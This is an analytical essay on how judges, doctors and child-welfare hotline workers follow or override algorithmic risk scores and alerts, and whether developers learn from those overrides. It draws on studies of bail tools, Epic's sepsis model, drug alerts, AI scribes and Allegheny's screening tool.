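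These results should worry anyone who hopes to improve a tool by studying overrides. Most judges in this city were no better than chance at picking out bad advice, so a developer who pooled all the judges' disagreements with the tool would have collected a lot of noise. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that the study covered 62 judges. All of them were free to ignore the algorithm, but the overrides worth learning from would have come from only about six, and identifying those six took random assignment and elaborate statistics.

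Following the advice does not always lead to better decisions, though. The first randomised trial of risk scores in real court cases took place in Wisconsin and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that rates defendants on their age and criminal history. Across 1,891 cases, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but seeing it made no detectable difference to their error rates. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which analyses the same trial, found that the tool's recommendations were less accurate than the judges' unaided decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. Judges in the trial may therefore have been right to reject some of the advice.

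In a larger trial in Utah, judges departed from the same tool in the opposite direction and were generally harsher than it was. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions made with and without the assessment in 9,855 cases, which the judges decided from paper files alone. When they could see the tool's advice, they imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 46.1% of all cases. When they couldn't, their decisions went against its unseen recommendation to release in 52.7%. Since the tool recommended release in roughly two-thirds of cases, these figures imply that judges went against about 72% of the recommendations to release when they saw them and about 80% when they didn't.

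Judges can reject most of a tool's advice and still be influenced by it. When the tool recommended release, judges who saw the recommendation granted it in about 28% of cases, compared with about 20% when judges didn't see it. A developer who looked only at the 72% of recommendations that judges rejected would conclude that the tool had failed, and would miss the effect because measuring it requires a comparison group.

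Virginia introduced a risk tool in 2003 to divert low-risk people from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that its effect on judges declined over time. Their simulation suggested that full compliance would have meant less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. Pruss, reviewing the same research, notes that judges spared some young defendants the longer sentences that the tool's advice would have produced. But judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

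### Advice as cover

Kentucky is the clearest case of judges changing their decisions because of a recommendation. Its bail judges already had access to a risk level for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

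Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, who now got a lenient recommendation, with those just above it, who did not, and checked how the gap between them changed after June 2011. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had used it in about 80% of cases before the change, and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases. It also raised them by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though the risk level could hardly have told judges anything new about these defendants.

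Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may hold the judge responsible, but a judge who followed a recommendation can share the responsibility with whoever designed it. The personal loss in McLaughlin and Spiess's model could arise in the same way. Albright's results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they read it as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

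Judges who were free to ignore the advice often followed it, because it made it easier to take a decision they may already have favoured. This helps to explain why Pennsylvania's note had so little effect. The legislature wanted judges to send fewer low-risk people to prison, but a judge who does so can be criticised if one of them reoffends. If the Commission had taken the Carnegie Mellon students' advice, the note would have meant "low risk", which might have given judges some protection. "Additional Information" gives them none, because a judge who chose a lighter sentence after seeing it could not claim that the tool had rated the defendant low risk.

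## Doctors and clinical decision support

Medicine is a better field than sentencing for studying how refusal affects developers, because a company that sells software to hospitals can lose sales when doctors ignore its tool. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had no sales to lose when judges ignored its tool. Medicine is also the only field in which Kawakami and colleagues argue that refusal has already worked. In their account, developers built tools without consulting doctors, doctors ignored the tools, researchers investigated why, and later designers involved doctors.

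### Decades of tools that doctors ignored

In 1995 Jeremy Wyatt and Douglas Altman asked in the *British Medical Journal* whether prognostic models, which predict how a patient will fare, were "clinically useful or quickly forgotten". In *Unremarkable AI* (2019), Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman wrote that almost all the clinical decision support tools of the previous 30 years had failed when they left the laboratory. Doctors rarely used them, and researchers who looked into the failures blamed poor fit with hospital work more than poor predictions.

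Yang had already led a field study, published in 2016, of how hospitals decide who should get a mechanical heart pump. The pump can keep someone with end-stage heart failure alive, but many patients die soon after the operation. The doctors nevertheless felt no need for a prediction of who would survive, because they regarded most patients as textbook cases. They also made their decisions on ward rounds, in hallways and in meetings, and hardly ever at a computer. Senior cardiologists and surgeons made the decisions, while nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators used the computers. A prediction on a screen was therefore unlikely to reach the person making the decision, however accurate it was. A developer looking only at usage figures would not have learned how the doctors made their decisions or why they felt no need for a prediction.

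The tool that Yang and colleagues designed in response prepares slides for the meeting where the team discusses a patient, and puts a small chart of predicted survival in the top right corner. Doctors who agree with the chart can pass over it, but everyone in the room can see when it contradicts them. The designers expected this to put social pressure on senior physicians to explain themselves. They also thought junior staff might find it easier to disagree by pointing at the chart than by claiming to know better. The designers used some of what they had learned about how doctors work to make a prediction harder to ignore. Research on doctors can therefore help developers reduce doctors' freedom to ignore predictions, whereas the failure-loop argument assumes that developers who study doctors will end up giving them what they need.

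Nobody knows whether the slides would have improved decisions. The hospitals would not let the team show predictions for current patients, so the 17 heart-pump clinicians it interviewed reacted to invented cases.

Kawakami and colleagues also cite Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's health system developed with its own clinicians to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a good example of design around doctors' habits, because nurses watched the scores and phoned doctors about patients at high risk, so the doctors did not have to consult the tool. But unlike a company with hundreds of customers, Duke was the developer, the buyer and the users' employer, and could find out what its doctors thought without waiting for a contract to lapse.

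Doctors of equal standing can also respond differently to similar tools. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to help assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. In all three departments, the tools' findings often conflicted with the radiologist's first impression, and the tools gave no reason. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the findings into account, by working out how each one related to their own reading of the image. Those in the other two looked at the findings and set them aside. Status can't explain the difference, since the hospital and the profession were the same. A developer who knew only that the hospital was still paying for all three tools could not have known that radiologists were disregarding two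 of them.

The histories of three kinds of product are a better test of whether doctors' software improved, because the growing number of research papers that Kawakami and colleagues cite can't show that.

### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug that might interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction, hospital software usually displays a warning. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and the software records the choice, so its developers get more information about disagreement than most tools provide.

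*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The alerts had already been screened to reduce the number of unimportant ones, but doctors and other prescribers accepted only 40%. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, though the sample came from the 62 people who overrode alerts most often, so the figure may not hold for everyone. After three years, the practices had about 14,900 overrides on file. If the sample is representative, most of these were responses to alerts that should not have appeared. Some of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to heart damage or a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

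The failure-loop argument implies that override rates should have fallen as developers used this information, but there is little sign that they have. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, began their review by noting concern about an increase. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys or that the kidneys clear, a higher rate than in most of the earlier hospital studies it cites. It suggests that doctors were seeing more alerts than before and had grown tired of them. In January 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* still described override rates that can exceed 90%. These studies cover different alerts in different places, so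 they don't establish a trend, but they do show that very high override rates have persisted through more than a decade of research.

Some products did change. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital record system, introduced in 2016, that shows drug warnings without pop-up windows. But changing how a warning appears is easier than deciding to drop it. If the software fails to warn of an interaction and a patient dies, the hospital and the developer may both be held responsible. An unnecessary warning takes a doctor a few seconds and costs the developer nothing. Doctors' refusals have probably had so little effect here because the people who could remove useless alerts gain little by doing so, even though the overrides show which alerts those are.

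### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals, is the best-documented example of a company that rebuilt a tool doctors were ignoring. Its first sepsis model gave each patient a regularly updated score, and hundreds of hospitals used the score to trigger alerts.

In June 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all patients. By those figures, about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Epic replied, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that hospitals could adjust the threshold and that in real use the model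 would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have gone unnoticed. That is a real benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for roughly every 38 alerts.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traced part of the tool's inaccuracy to how Epic had defined the start of sepsis. Epic counted it from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis rather than when patients developed it. The usual measure of such a model is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened and got 0.63.

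Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model, lets each hospital train it on local patients, and adopts an international definition of sepsis that Epic chose with help from doctors at leading hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits to four health systems, with each version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

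| Range across four health systems | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, and roughly halved the number of patients a doctor would have to check to find one with sepsis. It still produces many false alarms, and a hospital has to deal with, or silence, 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will develop within 12 hours. It also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and this requirement left out 30% of the patients who had sepsis at Michigan.

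Hospitals in that study were already acting on the new alerts, and an alert may lead a doctor to order the tests that later count as evidence of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by running the new version silently during 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The model's AUROC was 0.89 on Epic's chosen definition and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the 0.89 fell to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent accuracy still seems to come from doctors' own suspicions, though excluding scores from after the first antibiotics or blood cultures caused no similar drop.

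The product improved, but it is harder to establish whether it improved because doctors ignored it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and gave no reason more specific than wanting to improve the software. The published study can't have started the rebuild, although it may have influenced it. STAT, in *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026), reports that the first version sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off. When a hospital turns off an alert because its doctors have stopped reading it, their refusal should reach the developer. This is the strongest support for Kawakami and colleagues' claim in any of the three product histories, but Epic has not said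 that this is why it rebuilt the software.

The improvement has also been slow to reach doctors. Dutta and colleagues report that in May 2025, more than two years after the new version's release, 125 health care organisations were running the first version and 78 the new one. By August, 95 were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the old one. Michigan used the first version for its alerts until it switched, apparently in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had shown how poor it was. Switching takes work because a hospital has to match its records to the model's inputs and train it on local patients.

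Doctors do respond to some sepsis alerts. At five hospitals using TREWS, a tool from Johns Hopkins University, clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38%, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. Mortality was 19% lower among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours, though their sepsis may have been the easiest to recognise. So the indifference to Epic's first version did not come from a general dislike of sepsis software.

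### The software doctors could not refuse

Doctors can ignore a sepsis alert because they decide on treatment, but they have to use the electronic health record system that displays it. Once their hospital has bought the system, they must order drugs, read test results and write notes in it, because colleagues and the billing office depend on what it contains.

US hospitals adopted these systems with the help of tens of billions of dollars in federal stimulus money. The January 2026 paper on allergy alerts says that they did so without fixes for the systems' main limitations, which disrupted care. Doctors complained for years, especially about the time the systems took. In a survey quoted in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, 75% of clinicians said the electronic record contributed to burnout.

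Electronic records are the strongest evidence against the claim that status protects workers from bad software. Doctors had prestige, high pay and powerful professional bodies, but someone else chose the system, public money helped to pay for it, and using it was part of the job. In that respect they were in much the same position as a hotline worker with a mandatory risk score. A doctor can dismiss an alert because they have authority over that particular decision, but that authority does not extend to the hospital's choice of software.

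The complaints eventually helped create a market for AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, which listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the note for the record. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals using Epic's records had adopted such a tool by June 2025, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. An obvious explanation is that developers had finally built what doctors wanted.

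Doctors use AI scribes less than the adoption figures suggest. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that its health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and that by the end of March they were using it for 20.1% of visit notes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study of more than 1,800 users at five US hospitals, only 32% of whom used the tool in most of their visits. Users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, but no less time on records outside working hours. The reduction in documentation time was three times as large among those who used the tool in most visits. Frequent use may save more time, or the doctors whom the tool suits best may use it most.

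*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual for two months. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no detectable difference. A hospital that judged the two scribes by how much its doctors used them would have preferred DAX, even though it saved no measurable time. But both groups reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, so DAX may have helped in ways that the time spent on notes did not reflect.

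Evidence on burnout points the same way but is weaker. In a before-and-after comparison, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review of 13 scribe studies, describes the evidence as limited, partly because two products dominate it. The review could not rule out that another hospital would see no benefit.

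Scribes are a plausible case of developer learning because they respond to a real complaint. Doctors kept using electronic records and complained about them, which Hirschman called voice, rather than refusing to use them. The timing owes at least as much to technology, because doctors disliked typing notes long before language models could write a usable one. Hospitals also had their own reasons to buy scribes. Users in the five-hospital study saw an extra half a patient a week, worth $167 a month in revenue per clinician, and *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that adoption was higher among hospitals with heavier workloads and stronger finances. Doctors wanted both scribes and fewer useless drug alerts, but their employers would pay only for the scribes.

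### The price of disagreeing

So far, doctors have mostly been able to ignore individual alerts or findings without fear. Recent experiments with mock jurors suggest this may be changing.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists in two invented malpractice cases. In every version of one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. Half did when an AI tool had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the tool had found it.

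How the radiologist works with the tool also affects whether people blame them. In a follow-up with 282 participants, the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always wrongly disagreed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The second reading gives radiologists some protection when they disagree with the AI, but it takes more time.

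The effect extends beyond images and American jurors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. Half read that the AI had recommended the standard dose, and half that it had recommended a non-standard one. The doctor either followed or rejected the advice. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was non-standard, they thought accepting and rejecting it were about equally reasonable.

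A doctor who rejects a recommendation for the standard dose also departs from standard care, so that comparison mixes the effects of both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of rejecting the recommendation. These are the American participants' average ratings, where 7 means they strongly agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
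|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Although all four averages are on the favourable side of the scale, the same treatment, with the same bad outcome, looked less reasonable when the doctor had gone against the software. The difference was a modest 0.42 points for either dose.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model includes a personal penalty for departing from advice, and the mock-jury studies come close to measuring it. Because most malpractice claims settle before trial, the studies can't show how often real doctors face this penalty. They also can't show whether radiologists already defer to AI because of it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of the brain-bleed studies, thinks radiologists have good reason to defer: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

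An unnecessary scan carries little legal risk, so radiologists who want to avoid liability will follow up more of the AI's false alarms instead of overriding them, which is worse for patients. Developers would then lose the overrides that could help them identify false alarms.

Telling people how often the AI is wrong might reduce the pressure. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people start out believing that AI "gets everything perfect", and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. If he is right, hospitals and developers could protect doctors' freedom to disagree by publishing their tools' error rates.

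Hospitals can also limit the effect of a doctor ignoring a score. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, has connected Epic's score for patients who are getting worse directly to its rapid response teams, who attend to patients in sudden decline. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that a study of the combination found an 18% reduction in mortality. Doctors there can still disagree about treatment, but the alert reaches the team even if they ignore the score. If results like that hold up, a hospital whose doctors ignore a score will be able to send its alerts to a response team instead of asking the developer for a better score.

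## Child-abuse hotline workers and family risk scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, sets a default decision for the highest and lowest risk scores on its child-abuse hotline. Larimer County in Colorado tested a similar score that social workers could use or ignore. Overlapping groups of researchers built the two tools, so the counties differ mainly in their rules for using them and in how staff make decisions. The users in both counties belong to the same low-status occupation, which helps separate the effect of status from the effect of authority over a decision.

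The clearest case of a change made because workers wanted it comes from Allegheny. But if the failure-loop argument is right that developers learn from workers who are free to refuse a tool, the developers of the Colorado tool should have learned more.

### Allegheny's default decisions

State law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report of abuse, such as physical injury or sexual abuse, but lets the county choose which other reports to investigate, including those about neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored these discretionary reports. It uses hundreds of facts from public records about the people named in a report to predict whether a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

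Under the rules the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024, if a household with a child under 16 scores 18 to 20, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" message instead of the number and preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they do "regularly".

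Figures from the tool's first two years support the county. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children whom the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports 34%, for a slightly shorter period and a different selection of cases. Both rates are lower than the 54% at which bail judges overrode recommendations to detain, but the supervisors were still far from obeying the tool automatically.

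The difference in dates helps reconcile these figures with the fear of disagreeing "too often" that Kawakami and colleagues found among hotline staff. The override figures come from 2016 to 2018 and the fieldwork from July 2021. By then, workers said, they were less likely to disagree with the tool than before. They had grown used to it and had given up on improving it through feedback.

The override procedure helped to discourage overrides. The designers meant the supervisor's written explanation to prompt reflection and to report bad scores. Supervisors found the writing tedious, and one said that usually nobody acknowledged reading it. Those who did reply tended to defend the score.

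Caseworkers, who carry out the investigations, also put pressure on supervisors from the other direction by complaining about families they saw no reason to visit. Caseworkers never see the score, so supervisors who had followed it against their own judgement found the decision hard to explain. One call screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if it relied on the tool alone.

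### When the tool showed the wrong score

A software fault provided a rare chance to test whether these workers could recognise a bad score. From the tool's launch until December 2017, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if a family had no records of a certain kind. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and corrected versions.

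The decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the scores workers saw. Staff overrode the tool in 34% of all cases it marked for mandatory investigation, and in 43% of those it marked by mistake.

Hotline staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Investigators never see the score, so seeing a high one cannot explain the difference in services.

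In this study, a mistaken score is one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated 19 does not prove that a child was in danger, or that a worker who overrode the score was wrong. Still, the workers had noticed a real problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the underlying records, which showed the history the faulty queries had missed. Many workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

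For more than a year, the workers' decisions contained evidence of a fault in the tool. A developer could have compiled a good list of family records to check by looking for cases where staff investigated despite a low score and the investigation led to services. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not say that the fault was discovered through any such review. They suggest that workers might have spotted it themselves if the screen had shown the facts behind the score.

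The county deliberately told staff little about how the tool worked, because it worried that they would adjust the inputs to get the result they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff explored the tool themselves. They reran scores with one family member left out to see how much that person mattered, and guessed scores in advance as a game. One supervisor watched a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. The county's policy made it harder for staff to tell a fault from a surprising but correct score.

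### A score that workers could leave alone

The Larimer trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children whose households had been randomly assigned to have a score available or not. The tool came from Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a New Zealand research group. Like Allegheny's, its scores ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years.

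Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the latest reports. After the allegation was read aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, could look up the family's risk score if the family was in the treatment group. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score, but workers faced no consequences if they didn't and kept full control over the decision. According to their notes, teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

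Children in the treatment group had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. That result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because a difference at least that large would occur 6.8% of the time if the tool had no effect. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations, and narrowly met the threshold, at 4.6%. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them. They detected no change in repeat reports or in removals from home, although the trial was too small to provide much evidence about removals.

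Unexpectedly, the tool helped by changing which children teams investigated. Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without scores, and seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits for harm than their counterparts in the control group, which suggests that teams had become better at recognising families who did not need investigating. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

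Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them focus more on the current allegation, which the tool could not take into account. When a score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes and more often distinguished new events from old ones. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. These findings fit the explanation, but much of the evidence for it is word counts from notes of uneven quality.

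As in the Utah bail trial, a developer who looked only at how closely people followed the tool would have missed its effect. The researchers found the benefit because they had a control group and access to statewide hospital records. The workers' freedom to ignore the tool may well have made it more useful, but that freedom did not by itself give the developers the information to see this.

Recordings from Douglas County, also in Colorado, show more directly how teams talked about scores. The county had adopted a tool from the same New Zealand centre. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings that covered 207 reports. Only some of the teams had access to the score. The researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

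In one case, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but a score of 16 led one member to argue that they should take the uncertainty more seriously. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 made a team member uncomfortable with setting the new report aside just because the child already had an open case. The team contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation.

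Teams mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. Allegheny's staff had the same complaint about scores from about 10 to 14. The Douglas County screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, which could have helped workers interpret a 12, but nobody discussed it. A developer could learn from this that the display needs work. A log of overrides would not reveal the problem, because a 12 does not favor either decision and ignoring it therefore doesn't count as an override.

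When a score contradicted a team's view, members looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. Some of the reasons were good. The tool had no access to information about a child's injury in the current report, and one team suspected that it counted old allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its own view. Records of these disagreements would help a developer find some of the tool's blind spots, but not errors that the tool and the workers shared.

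The teams in Douglas rarely changed their minds, while those in Larimer seem to have chosen better. Timing may be one reason. Douglas workers were told to look at the score after they discussed the report and reached an initial view. Larimer teams looked at it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, when it could still influence what they talked about. The counties and studies also differ in other ways, and the Douglas recordings come from soon after the tool was introduced, so timing is only a plausible explanation.

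Eiermann and colleagues found no open resistance to the tool in Douglas. They suggest this may be partly because child welfare workers have shorter careers and weaker positions than judges. But the workers also had little to resist, because they only had to consult the score and could keep their original decision, which they usually did. Judges respond to advisory scores in much the same way, which suggests that control over the decision mattered more than the prestige of the job.

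### Would a mandatory threshold have helped?

Grimon and Mills examined whether children in the Larimer trial would have been even safer under a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score. No family was subject to such a rule, so they estimated its effect from the later hospital records of children whom teams had decided not to investigate.

In the control group, uninvestigated children with a score of 20 later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A mandatory rule would have reached these children and might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the harm index for the equivalent group was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Those teams had already found most of the children the rule was meant to catch, while still leaving other high-scoring families alone.

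Grimon and Mills conclude that the rule would have added comparatively little protection, particularly given the cost of the extra investigations. They do not show that it would have made children less safe. The comparison for children with a score of 20 is also imprecise, since a difference that large would arise by chance 7% of the time.

They also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided, by the following steps:

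1. Rank the children in the control group by score and suppose that the county investigates the top 30%, the same share as before.
2. Where the teams and the score would have made the same decision, use what actually happened to the child.
3. Where a team investigated but the score would not have, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
4. Where the score would have led to an investigation but the team decided against one, try a range of assumptions about how much good it would have done.

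The third step favours the algorithm, because some of those children probably did benefit from an investigation. Even so, under realistic assumptions, teams that could see the score did slightly better than the score alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

These estimates are not enough to decide whether Allegheny should drop its defaults. Allegheny's rule is weaker than a mandate because supervisors can override it. Its decisions also pass from one screener to one supervisor, whereas in Larimer a team of about five people had to agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that before Allegheny had the tool, staff investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. Allegheny introduced the tool and its default together, so we can't tell from this comparison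 how much the score would have achieved without the default.

### Racial gaps

Critics of these tools worry that records of past contact with the authorities will lead to more investigations of Black families. Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if Allegheny had investigated every child with a score of 15 or above. They also calculated the rates for the period before the tool was introduced.

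| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, staff alone | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Workers' disagreements with the tool therefore prevented a much larger gap. Staff considered the whole report rather than simply adjusting for race, and they discounted scores that seemed to reflect a family's long history with public services more than any present danger. But the hypothetical rule makes the tool look worse than most other thresholds would, since a threshold of 15 produces one of the largest gaps of any the researchers tried. The actual gap narrowed by only about two points after the tool was introduced.

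Studies of later versions report larger improvements. In a 2023 analysis summarised by the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared changes in reports the tool could affect with changes in those it could not. They estimated that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. A Stanford University evaluation commissioned by the county found that the overall gap in investigations had shrunk by 32% and the gap in removals within six months had disappeared, but the summary table in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* marks neither result as statistically significant. The evaluation also covers the first year of the pandemic, and other county policies changed alongside the tool.

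The county's summary describes the work by Rittenhouse and colleagues as independent. Two of its authors, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, lead a wider research programme on risk models in human services, and Vaithianathan's group built the Colorado tool. Their estimate therefore deserves less weight as outside confirmation than the county gives it, though these ties do not make it wrong.

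The county also cites an earlier version of the Colorado trial paper and marks its reductions in racial gaps as statistically significant. In the 2026 version, Grimon and Mills say that the tool's apparent effect on gaps in children's health is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They explain that the earlier result looked highly significant because they had incorrectly run a test across four disadvantaged groups. They still find that when teams could see the score, low-scoring Black children were investigated much less often, at rates close to those for other children. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so this result needs to be repeated in a larger trial.

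### What the developers changed, and for whom

Allegheny's tool has gone through several versions, and some of the changes address things that workers complained about.

| Change | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the faulty database queries | By the end of 2017 | Scores had been miscalculated |
| Added broad categories of allegation | 2018 | Workers wanted the allegation to count |
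| Stopped predicting repeat reports | November 2018 | High scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect |
| Stopped using public-assistance records and added birth records | November 2018 | None in the studies of the hotline |

The second change is a clear example of developers learning from workers. The first version scored a family's history without considering what the caller had just reported. Workers objected, and according to Kawakami and colleagues, the developers added the categories in response. The county had made it difficult for staff to depart from the tool, so complaints can sometimes improve a tool even when workers aren't free to ignore it.

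However, the change did little to increase the workers' confidence in the tool. Three years later, some did not know about the change. One told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then watched a score rise after new allegations were added to a case. The categories are also broad, so a screener can select "Parent/Child Conflict" but cannot tell the tool that the caller seems to have misunderstood a family's customs.

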